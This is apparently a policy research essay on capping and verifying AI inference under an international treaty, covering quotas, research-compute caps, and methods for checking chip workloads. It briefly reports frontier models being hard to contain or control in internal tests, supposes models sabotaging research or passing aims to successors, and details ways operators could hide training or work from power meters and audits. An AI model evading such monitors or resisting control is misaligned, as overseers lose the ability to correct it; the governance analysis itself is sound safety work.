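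The training cap could increase customers' dependence on a deployed model. Normally a developer replaces a model with a better one after a year or so, which keeps customers used to switching. Under a cap, there may be no better model to switch to, and customers could use the same one for a decade.

This argument has the least direct evidence. Operators can already substitute one model for another when customers accept lower quality. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass requests on some sensitive topics to Anthropic's next-most-capable model. A treaty could require operators of essential services to keep such a fallback ready and practise using it.

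A quota on total use would do less than that, because dependence on a model has little to do with the number of tokens used. A hospital that uses a model to triage patients may need fewer tokens in a year than one programmer's agents use in a week. Rationing could even concentrate use among the customers who would suffer most from losing it, because they would pay the most for a share of the quota.

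### Which limits would work against which threats

The table shows whether each of the five quantities defined earlier would restrict a given threat, assuming a quota generous enough for ordinary commercial service unless otherwise noted.

| Threat | Computing per answer | Speed of one connected system | Instances at once | Total computing | Volume of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer | Only if it needs long reasoning | No | No | No | No |
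| Mass automated attacks | No | Only if the attacks form one system | Yes, if set per customer | Yes, if set per customer | Yes, if set per customer |
| Coordinated agent team | Only if the count covers the whole team | Yes, if very low | Yes, if very low | Hardly | Hardly |
| Faster AI research | Hardly | Partly | Partly | Only if very low and covering internal use | Only if very low and covering internal use |
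| Economic dependence | No | No | Hardly | Hardly | Partly |

Some harms require only one answer to one user, such as a missing step in making a weapon. Suppose a model receives 10 billion requests a month and one in a billion elicits such an answer despite the safeguards. The chance of at least one harmful answer in a month is then over 99.99 per cent. Halving the number of requests lowers it only to 99.3 per cent. Getting it below 10 per cent would require rejecting about 99 per cent of requests, and a determined attacker would presumably keep trying to get one accepted.

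Better safeguards would do far more than a quota. Anthropic's Fable 5 safeguards act in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The company also sells one model under two names, as *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on computer security and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Unlike a quota, both measures depend on who the user is and what the user wants to do. Of the five quantities, only computing per answer could be useful to limit, since a model may need long reasoning to reach such an answer.

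The number of running copies matters much more for mass automated attacks, such as fraud against millions of people, because each extra copy reaches more victims. A worldwide quota would still be a poor defence, since the attackers would use only a tiny part of it. A limit on each customer would at least make them open many accounts or find another model.

A quota large enough for ordinary service would leave room for teams as large as any in the earlier table. At the assumed model size, the example monthly quota of 10^25 FLOP would allow 385 efforts like the Navier–Stokes one. Even with a model ten times larger, it would allow 38.

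A limit on the computing speed of each connected system is more promising, because it could restrict teams without restricting separate customer conversations. To rule out a team of 10,000 agents, the limit would have to be below about 5×10^17 FLOP/s, half the level at which Aguirre would require only a report. But the 45 agents that found 266 software flaws would fit on three H100s, so any limit that stopped them would stop almost all teamwork between agents.

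Limits that tight would also prevent useful work. Anthropic uses many agents to scan open-source software so that its maintainers can repair it, and an attacker needs only one flaw the maintainers have missed. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists restraint on AI abilities as one of three things that make advanced AI safer, along with progress in safety research and better evaluation of risks. A strict quota would add restraint but take away AI labour that could contribute to the other two. Regulators could exempt defensive and safety work, but a search for software flaws needs the same agents and about as many tokens whether the aim is to repair the flaws or exploit them.

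## Capping total use, or steering where the computing goes

A company that has to run a model less still owns the chips and will look for other uses for them. The effect of a deployment quota on safety therefore depends on what the company is allowed to do with the freed computing. MIRI's draft treaty does not limit how much anyone runs older models. Aguirre would impose a speed limit on every AI system, old or new. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would instead require companies to use a minimum share of their computing to serve customers, which would leave less for building stronger models.

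### Reasons for no limit and for a hard limit

Scher and colleagues have two reasons for not restricting inference, besides the difficulty of recalling released weights. They treat continued use of AI chips as a reward for joining the treaty. Countries that accept inspection keep their AI services and can buy new chips, while countries outside the treaty generally can't buy them. A cap on use would reduce that reward. They also argue that it is much easier for inspectors to tell whether a data centre is creating a new model than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence.

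The argument about inspection holds only while inference is fairly harmless, which is the drafters' condition for not restricting it. A cap on total use would also avoid some of the difficulty of inspection, because inspectors can count operations without knowing what each one was for.

Aguirre argues that a treaty between rivals needs hard limits that leave little room for dispute, and that computing is easy to count. Capping the computing behind a model and limiting its speed could probably prevent AI from improving itself beyond human control. The same limits would apply to every system, so regulators would not need a separate register of grandfathered models.

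But Aguirre admits that such limits are blunt and, unless set quite low, probably won't stop AI that could seriously disrupt society. The plan therefore adds strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and licences with tougher conditions for more capable models. The speed limit is a backstop against the most extreme outcome, so it can allow millions of ordinary instances.

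### Minimum shares and the age rule

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. In response, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, sets out a series of rules for American companies, starting with the simplest.

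The simplest option is a pause on improving the most capable models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing to run inference for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

A longer-lasting version would require a company to devote, for example, at least 70 per cent of its computing to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else, including research that makes models more capable. Auditors would check only that the company had released the code and results, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether a project improves safety or capability. A company would gain little from hiding capability research in the safety share, because its rivals could read it. The government would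 also measure how capable the best models were and adjust the minimums to match.

Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Newer models could still serve customers. This rule would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and would delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its aims on to its successor. On Jaffe and Sherburn's short research tasks, models' efficiency doubled about every three months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model would need about eight times as much computing for experiments as a new one to reach the same score.

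Under a training cap, the age rule would stop having any effect within nine months, because nobody could train a better model and every retained model would by then be old enough. A treaty would instead need a fixed level of ability above which no model may do AI research, which Lifland and Dean (2026) call a freeze in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They judged a cap on research computing to be about as good as an age rule or a freeze, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two approaches, because a cap slows research immediately and the other rules have longer-term benefits.

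The details of these proposals are still changing quickly. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. That month, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a simpler rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project. The rule would directly cap capability research at, for example, 15 per cent of a company's computing. Capability research here means any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes experiments, generating training data, training, and using models internally to help with any of these.

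In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing and raises customer use from 19 to 51 per cent. The rest goes to systems that check for misuse, other research and idle chips. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think this would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

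### What the one-year estimate depends on

Larsen and Dean call the one-year figure a rough estimate. Any such estimate depends on how much research slows when a company has less computing for it. Companies use research computing to run experiments, run AI agents that do research, and train the final model. A cap reduces all three. But a company keeps the models it has already trained, and its total computing continues to grow.

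*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for the delay, based on an AI Futures Project scenario in which 18 months pass between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts. The pace of progress is φ(xK)^ε, where K is the company's total computing, x is the share spent on capability research, and φ rises as the models doing the research improve. Gan assumes that total computing doubles every six months and sets ε at 1/2, so halving x cuts the pace to 71 per cent of its former level.

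Under these assumptions, the explosion takes T months, where 2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1)/m and m is the square root of the ratio of the new research share to the old one. Halving the share lengthens the explosion from 18 months to about 22.

In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research starts with 66 per cent of computing, counting the customer traffic that the company also trains on. Cutting that share to 15 per cent makes m about 0.48 and the delay about nine months, fairly close to their estimate. The table applies the formula to other cuts from 66 per cent and to slower growth in computing.

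| New research share | Delay if computing doubles every 6 months | Every 9 months | If computing does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 7 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 15% | 9 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| 5% | 17 months | 22 months | 47 months |

A cap on research's share of computing loses its effect as total computing grows. If computing doubles every six months, 15 per cent of the total will equal the company's original research computing after about 13 months. In Gan's model, the delay can therefore never exceed that, however long the cap stays in force. With the same cap, a treaty that also stopped the growth of computing would cause a much longer delay.

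The delay depends more on the length of the intelligence explosion than on ε. If AI agents do most of the research, a cap reduces both the labour and the experiments, so ε could be close to 1. That would raise the delay only from nine months to twelve. If the explosion would take six months without a cap instead of 18, the same cap would add less than five months. The 18 months is a judgement, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

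Better algorithms could also shorten the delay. Carlsmith argues that governments will find it harder to restrain algorithmic research than access to computing, so any computing that escapes a limit will become more powerful over time. The same applies to the 15 per cent of computing that a cap allows.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which the length of tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to computing growth. If computing grows half as fast, so does task length. Under that model, limiting the growth of computing matters more in the long run than a single cut in the share used for research. The assumption can be disputed, because researchers might keep finding better algorithms even if their computing stopped growing.

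Some recent evidence suggests that research computing matters a great deal. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to expand its research computing as AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this expansion reduces AI's share to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research computing would slow a company even if it had excellent AI researchers.

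The AI Futures Project does not think reallocation is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (December 2026) called for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. The essay replied to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Where the freed chips go

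Gan quotes an Anthropic filing that describes the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. If a company can move chips between uses this easily, a ceiling on the computing used to serve customers will free chips for research.

Suppose a ceiling forced the company in Larsen and Dean's example to halve its service to customers, and it moved the freed chips to capability research. Before the reallocation, when customers use 19 per cent of the computing and research uses 64 per cent, this would increase research computing by 15 per cent and, by Gan's formula, make research about 7 per cent faster. After the reallocation, it would raise research's share of the computing from 19 to 44.5 per cent and make research about 53 per cent faster, undoing most of what the reallocation had achieved.

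A company with fewer customers would also have less money for new chips. But Gan notes that one leading developer buys most of its computing through multi-year commitments made well in advance, so this effect would take time. Moving chips also has drawbacks. Anthropic warns in the same filing that infrastructure it has leased or dedicated to one purpose may not suit its later needs well.

Under a verified training cap, a company can't legally use the chips freed by a ceiling on customer use to train a larger model. It could still use them to run small experiments, put AI agents to work on better training methods, or serve customers with models that have no quota. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing software research builds up unused improvements. These could cause a sudden jump in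 ability when training resumes, or another country could steal them. A ceiling on customer use could add to this build-up by freeing chips for software research. If the treaty also restricts research, as MIRI's does, and inspectors can enforce the restriction, the chips must go to permitted work or stand idle.

A ceiling and a minimum share can also conflict. Suppose a company has a million H100s, must use at least 70 per cent of its running chips to serve customers, and may use no more than 400,000 to serve them. It can run at most about 571,000 chips in total, because 400,000 is 70 per cent of that. It would have to switch off the other 429,000, and inspectors would have to check that they stayed off.

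Gan's main result is also evidence against always putting customers first. Gan compares taking extra computing for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. If all the chips used for capability research could serve customers once that research was finished, taking computing from customers would reduce risk more per unit of service lost, by 0.084 against 0.062 on Gan's scale. If none of them could, taking it from capability research would be better, at 0.111.

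This does not settle what a treaty should do about retained models. In Gan's model, risk depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it improves, but not on how much customers use it. The model also assumes the company will finish developing more capable AI, which a training cap is meant to prevent.

Unlimited use of old models is the right policy if inspectors can verify the limits on training and research, and if the models can't cause a catastrophe no matter how many copies run. A speed limit on each system is better if large teams of agents are the main danger and regulators can tell which computations belong to the same system.

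Reserving a minimum share of computing for customers suits late 2026, when companies can still train stronger models and no treaty limits them. This policy assumes that more research is more dangerous than more customer use. A ceiling on total use makes sense only after governments can verify limits on training and research, and only if ordinary use has become dangerous or has grown beyond what anyone can supervise. Before then, a ceiling on customer use could make the situation worse.

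### Setting the level of a ceiling

The simplest ceiling would freeze use at its level on a chosen date, and it would restrict operators very quickly. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and expects the pace to slow. If operators were using all their capacity on the day of the freeze and growth continued at that rate, the ceiling would cover 47 per cent of capacity after six months, 22 per cent after a year and 5 per cent after two years. Even if capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, the ceiling would cover 40 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after two.

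The choice of date would matter as much as the choice of unit. At 4.6-fold annual growth, moving the date back by a year would cut everyone's quota by 78 per cent. If governments announced a future date, companies could run pointless tasks beforehand to earn a larger quota. Governments would do better to choose a date before negotiations became public, although they might not have reliable records of use that far back.

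A freeze would also probably preserve much of the existing difference in computing between countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China, and argues that this lets it run more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the military. China would therefore have little reason to accept quotas based on past use, and the United States would have little reason to accept equal quotas.

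Regulators could instead tie the ceiling to how many agents an operator can supervise. In the earlier example, checking the false alarms from 10,000 agents took 50 people. On the same assumptions, an operator with 200 reviewers on duty could run 40,000 agents, or 400,000 if its monitors raised a tenth as many false alarms. Because an operator could reduce false alarms by making its monitors less sensitive, inspectors would have to stage misbehaviour and check that the monitors caught it.

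Lifland and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea, in which independent assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government sets a maximum, such as an existential risk of less than 1 per cent a month. A risk of 1 per cent every month amounts to 11 per cent over a year, so a government would presumably want a much lower limit. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best approach if regulators can do it well, but acknowledge that relying on subjective estimates leaves it open to incompetence or abuse.

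Limiting the supply of chips would cap total use without requiring anyone to measure it. The MIRI draft lets the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues included this power so that no country could accumulate enough chips to build superintelligence soon after leaving the treaty. They would allow enough production to replace ageing chips and expand the stock modestly. Their draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips, so the world's AI computing and the total use of old models would grow slowly.

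One advantage of this indirect cap is that inspectors already have to track chips to enforce the training cap. But it would apply to all models alike, so a retained model and a small medical one would compete for the same chips. It also wouldn't reduce use at first, because chips already in service would keep running. Scher and colleagues mention a total ban on new AI chips as an alternative if monitoring production proves impossible. Capacity would then fall as old chips wore out, typically within a few years.

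Governments could also tax deployment instead of setting a fixed ceiling. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a tax that depends on a model's abilities, combined with limits on research computing. A tax would let the most valuable uses continue, but regulators could not be sure how much it would reduce total use. Without the limits on research, the tax would have the same flaw as a ceiling, because it would make serving customers less attractive than building new models.

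### Whether internal use should count

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A ceiling on customer use would not affect a model used only inside the company, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

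A quota should therefore count internal use, but that also includes safety tests and misuse monitoring. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing used for misuse checks rises from 4 to 11 per cent as the company serves more customers. If the quota counted those checks, an operator could serve more customers by checking less. Regulators would do better to exempt monitoring and safety tests, and have an auditor confirm that the exempt computing is used as the company claims.

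A minimum share for customers limits internal use automatically, but it could encourage companies to release models they would otherwise hold back. If demand for the older models did not fill the 70 per cent, a company might release a riskier one to attract customers. The rule could avoid this by letting companies switch chips off instead.

Companies could also disguise internal use as customer use. Lifland warns that a company might have a model do AI research through its public service and use the results internally, or might use another company's public model for its research. Two developers could buy computing from each other, each counting the other's researchers as customers. A minimum share for customer use would have to exclude AI research, whoever paid for it.

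A treaty could also require safety tests before internal use begins. A forum post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a company register each new version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The company could keep training that version during the wait, because blocking training would let unused algorithmic improvements build up. When a treaty takes effect, it could apply the same wait to unreleased models, so that inspectors could test each one before its developer used it.

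## Measuring how much a model is being run

A waiting period for new models, a quota on old ones and a minimum share for customers all require inspectors to know what a company's chips are doing. Suppose a company reports that it used 5×10^24 FLOP last month to run one retained model for its customers. An inspector would have to check how much computing the chips did, whether it was inference or training, which model they ran, and what the work was for.

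The amount of computation is the easiest thing to check, as long as inspectors need only an upper limit. Telling inference from training is harder, though several experiments in 2026 did it with high accuracy. To identify which model was run, inspectors have to re-run a sample of the company's computations, which requires a record that the company can't alter. Nobody has a reliable way to check what the computation was for.

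The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that outsiders could verify immediately or in the near future. But David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools are not ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty that paused training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. How well verification works depends largely on how hard the company is trying to cheat.

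### How much computing the chips did

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run and their peak speed gives the most computation they could have performed. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month and can perform at most 2.6×10^25 FLOP. If they average 20 per cent of their peak speed, they perform only about 5×10^24, a fifth of that maximum. The difference matters only if the quota limits operations performed rather than capacity. Inspectors would then need to know what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached, which normally only the operator's own software measures.

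Readings from a power meter on the supply cable are harder to falsify. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how well such a meter could limit hidden work on Nvidia's A100 chip in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* A chip's power draw is rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is the power the chip draws whatever it is doing.

However, r ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules on the A100, depending mostly on the number format. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.2, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The same power reading can therefore correspond to many different amounts of work, and an operator whose declared work took little energy could use the difference for undeclared work.

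Kimpson and colleagues calculated β, the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. If the declared work takes up a fraction h of the chip's capacity, β is the smaller of these two limits:

- the energy limit, h(r₁ − r₀)/r₂ + b
- the time limit, (1 − h)γ

Here r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r₂ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, b allows for uncertainty about P₀, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work can run in another format. The measured values of r₁, r₀ and r₂ were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules. With b at 0.26 and γ at 2, the amount of hidden work the meter can't rule out is greatest when the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip. It then equals 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity, which is possible because 8-bit operations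 run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones.

Perhaps no real schedule reaches that worst case. But when Kimpson and colleagues ran honest and cheating workloads that used equal energy, the cheating ones hid up to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity, which is still far too much for a quota to be effective.

If the verifier also re-runs the declared work on its own chips and measures the energy, the worst case falls to 0.34. The figure stays near 1 unless the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which no deployable method can yet establish independently. Assuming that hidden work takes as much energy as a layer of a real language model lowers the worst case to 0.071, and a tighter estimate of P₀ lowers it to 0.059. These figures come from one type of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter instead of an external meter. They leave open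 how to extend the limit to a whole data centre.

With h at zero, the formula implies that an operator could declare a chip idle and still hide work equal to 26 per cent of its capacity. No work can be hidden on a chip without power, so inspectors could enforce a quota much more easily by having the operator disconnect chips from power than by asking it to run them less.

### The company's own accounts

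Inspectors can't tell from physical measurements how a site's computing is divided among customers, research and safety work, so they need the company's records. Larsen and Dean propose checking their cap on capability research with a system called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, which resembles financial accounting but tracks chip-hours instead of money.

The company logs the chip-hours, type of chip and time for every job it runs. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code, the data and any other jobs or agents that the job started. For customer use, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text later goes into training. For internal use, it records the research jobs that the model launched, and for misuse monitors, it records the work they were monitoring.

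The company then converts the hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the ratios it used. A thousand hours on Nvidia's B200 could count as a little over 2,000 H100-hours or as about 10,000, depending on which number formats the company compared. A company could also make research's share of its compute look smaller by running research on a type of chip with a low ratio.

AI classifiers and employees then sort the jobs into those that could make models more capable and those that couldn't. The company also estimates how much computing capacity was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

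Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as something other than capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they used. If a tenth of that computing were actually capability research, the chance of including at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If the share were 2 per cent, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. A reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

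Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides this into checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the company's account, and that the company has no compute the auditor can't see. Outside estimates offer a rough cross-check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute that five leading developers use for research and for inference, and Epoch AI publishes a 90 per cent credible interval for each estimate. A company would need to explain a disclosure far outside the interval, but the intervals are too wide to confirm compliance with a quota.

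Larsen and Dean argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Larsen and Dean worry most about computing that is missing from the company's records and capability research labelled as something else. Either can happen without deliberate deception, if people under pressure to meet a target keep resolving doubtful cases in the company's favour.

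Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error within about 6 per cent even under that pressure. They estimated this figure by analysing the ways a company might cheat and the measures that would limit each one, not by measuring errors in an audit. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say that they are not very confident in any given detail. The 6 per cent figure is a different quantity from the 0.059 in the power experiments, which describes hidden work on a single chip.

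If the 6 per cent is a share of all the company's computing, how much it matters depends on what the treaty limits. A company that reported using 15 per cent for capability research could be using 21 per cent, which by Gan's formula would make research about 18 per cent faster. A company that reported using 51 per cent to serve customers could be using 57 per cent, an error of about an eighth. But the error could be larger than the whole quota if the treaty limited a single retained model that takes up 5 per cent of the company's computing.

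### Whether the chips were training

Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate requests, so inspectors can look for heavy traffic between chips to distinguish training from inference. Training also changes a model's weights, which inference doesn't do, so inspectors could watch whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that this would be feasible in less than three years. They considered number format an unreliable sign, because developers have trained large models in the 8-bit formats that people often associate with inference.

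Most of the recent experiments measure power draw. Each training step ends with an update to the weights. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip briefly draws less power. In a large run, thousands of chips also stop calculating at the same time, about once a second, to exchange results. The power draw of the whole data centre then rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference lacks this rhythm because requests start and finish at different times.

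Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and improved their classifier in response. The operator controls the hardware that produces the readings, so the method needs chips that prevent tampering with the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. Their classifier had the most trouble with a disguise that scatters small weight updates among ordinary inference, until they added a rule that detects the dip in power during an update.

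*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had described. The monitor learned what the declared work looked like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated readings from a whole data centre's meter. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

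| Study | What it measured | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, at least 98% with the added rule |
| Kimpson | Current, one chip | 100% of five-second windows caught | At least 99.9% of windows caught |
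| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power, whole data centre | At least 96% of five-minute windows caught | 27% of windows caught, at least 87% of runs over a day |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because each study tested different disguises. Kimpson's near-perfect result doesn't cover the scattered updates that were difficult for the earlier classifiers, and it comes from one chip running a model with only 168 million parameters.

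The methods of disguising training that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. In small-scale tests, the methods that best evaded the data-centre meter needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. At those rates, a training run that normally takes 10^24 FLOP would take 1.9 to 3.7×10^24 FLOP to hide.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed training. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour. The true rate for busy chips is very uncertain, because less than half an hour of the declared work was inference and the rest was idle time. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raise alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. The data-centre meter avoids separate alarms from each chip by treating the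 whole site as one signal, but other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger it.

Kimpson's method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When the recordings left out one legitimate kind of work, the monitor flagged all of it, which inspectors would notice. When the recordings included training, the monitor did not flag training, and there was no sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and then run some training themselves to check that the monitor flags it. They would also have to record on several days, because a monitor based on a short recording from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. A company that serves many models would need recordings of every kind of work, and Kimpson did not test that case.

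None of these signals can show whether inference is part of training. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to generating attempts at tasks, and a power meter can't detect whether the developer will later train on them. Larsen and Dean's logs would include an entry for text that later goes into training, but an auditor would have to trace the text to check that entry.

### Which model the chips ran

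An operator with a quota on a large retained model has an incentive to report that it ran a smaller one. An inspector can check this by running the declared model on a random sample of recorded requests and answers. The model can calculate the probability of each token in a finished answer in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again one token at a time.

The two results won't match exactly even if the operator is honest. A model usually picks at random among the likely next tokens. Rounding causes further differences, because chips add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing. A tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

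*DiFR* (2025) presents a method for checking inference despite these differences. It handles the deliberate randomness by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The operator declares the seed along with the weights, number format and sampling settings. In one common way of sampling, the program adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, an inspector can calculate which token should have been picked and by what margin. If the operator's output has a different token, the mismatch is probably harmless when the two totals are almost equal, but a larger gap is suspicious. By combining the evidence from many tokens, the inspector can test for a lower-precision copy of the right model as well as for a different model.

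*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this kind of check against a thief who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in the model's answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity usable for smuggling, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. At that level, a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. This is good evidence that inspectors can tie answers closely to a declared model, but it does not measure how often they would catch an operator who substitutes another one.

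Checking a sample of answers would take little compute. If 1 per cent of answers came from an undeclared model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. If a company processed 480 trillion tokens a month, checking one in a million of them would take about 10^20 FLOP a month for a model with 100 billion active parameters. One H100 running at 20 per cent of its peak could do this in less than six days.

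The sample is useful only if the operator can't leave out the answers it wants to hide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device calculates hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later pick a fingerprint and demand the data it was calculated from.

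A record of what crosses a building's boundary does not cover the work done inside. A thousand agents in one building can reason and exchange messages for a week and send out only a single page. In principle, an inspector could regenerate this text from the inputs and random seeds, but one early rounding difference would change everything after it. The operator would therefore have to save the intermediate text, and inspectors would have to check it step by step.

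Two operators can produce the same tokens with very different numbers of operations, because one may repeat more work than the other. A server may store its intermediate results for a long conversation or calculate them again for each new message, and it may run a request twice after a fault. Repeated work counts toward a quota in FLOP performed but not toward one in tokens. An operator could also falsely claim that its chips were repeating old work, so the logs would have to record repeats for inspectors to check.

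Customers' privacy limits what anyone can re-run. Larsen and Dean's logs include transcripts of customers' requests only where the company hasn't promised to delete them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on checks between rival states, lists the privacy of AI users first among the properties its system should have. Its design combines network taps with re-running, and the checks take place in a sealed environment so that auditors don't see customers' data. The equipment is meant to be quick for engineers to fit to existing data centres, but the paper offers a high-level design for others to criticise, not a working system. If a company deletes a request at once, inspectors can't check it later, even in a sealed environment.

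### What the work was for

An inspector who knows exactly how many tokens a model has written may still not know whether it was helping a hospital or looking for ways to attack one. Recent experiments support the MIRI drafters' view that inspectors can detect new training much more easily than dangerous use of an existing model. Weight updates leave a physical trace that takes substantial resources to hide, whereas dangerous inference uses the same operations as any other inference.

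The best current method is to classify the logs. For a company's internal use, information about each job may be more helpful than the text. If an agent rewrote a training program and then started 50 experiments, the logs would link those experiments to the agent, whatever name the project had in its instructions. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define capability research precisely, but they don't think the exact boundary matters as long as work outside it can't improve models much.

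That approach is less useful when applied to customers, because the company can't see what they do with an answer. Scher and Thiergart assume that many apparently unrelated customers of a cloud provider may be working for a single actor, who can divide a project among them or carry it out in stages. A classifier that reads one account at a time could then find nothing wrong with any part of the project. Comparing accounts would help, but inspectors or companies would have to examine far more private data.

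### Which quantities inspectors could measure now

The table lists the best measurement available with current tools for each of the five quantities that a deployment quota might limit. It covers only chips that inspectors know about.

| Quantity | Best present measurement | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing over a period | Number of chips, hours and peak speed | Very small for chip-hours; about five times too high for FLOP performed if chips reach 20% of their peak |
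| Speed of one connected system | Combined peak speed of a site | Small for the site; unknown for a system that is part of a site or covers several |
| Instances at once | Operator's logs, or the site's speed divided by the speed of one instance | Tenfold or more if the operator misstates the model's size |
| Volume of use | Operator's count of tokens, with sample re-runs | No measured figure |
| Computing per answer | Operator's logs | No measured figure, and one task can cover many answers and accounts |

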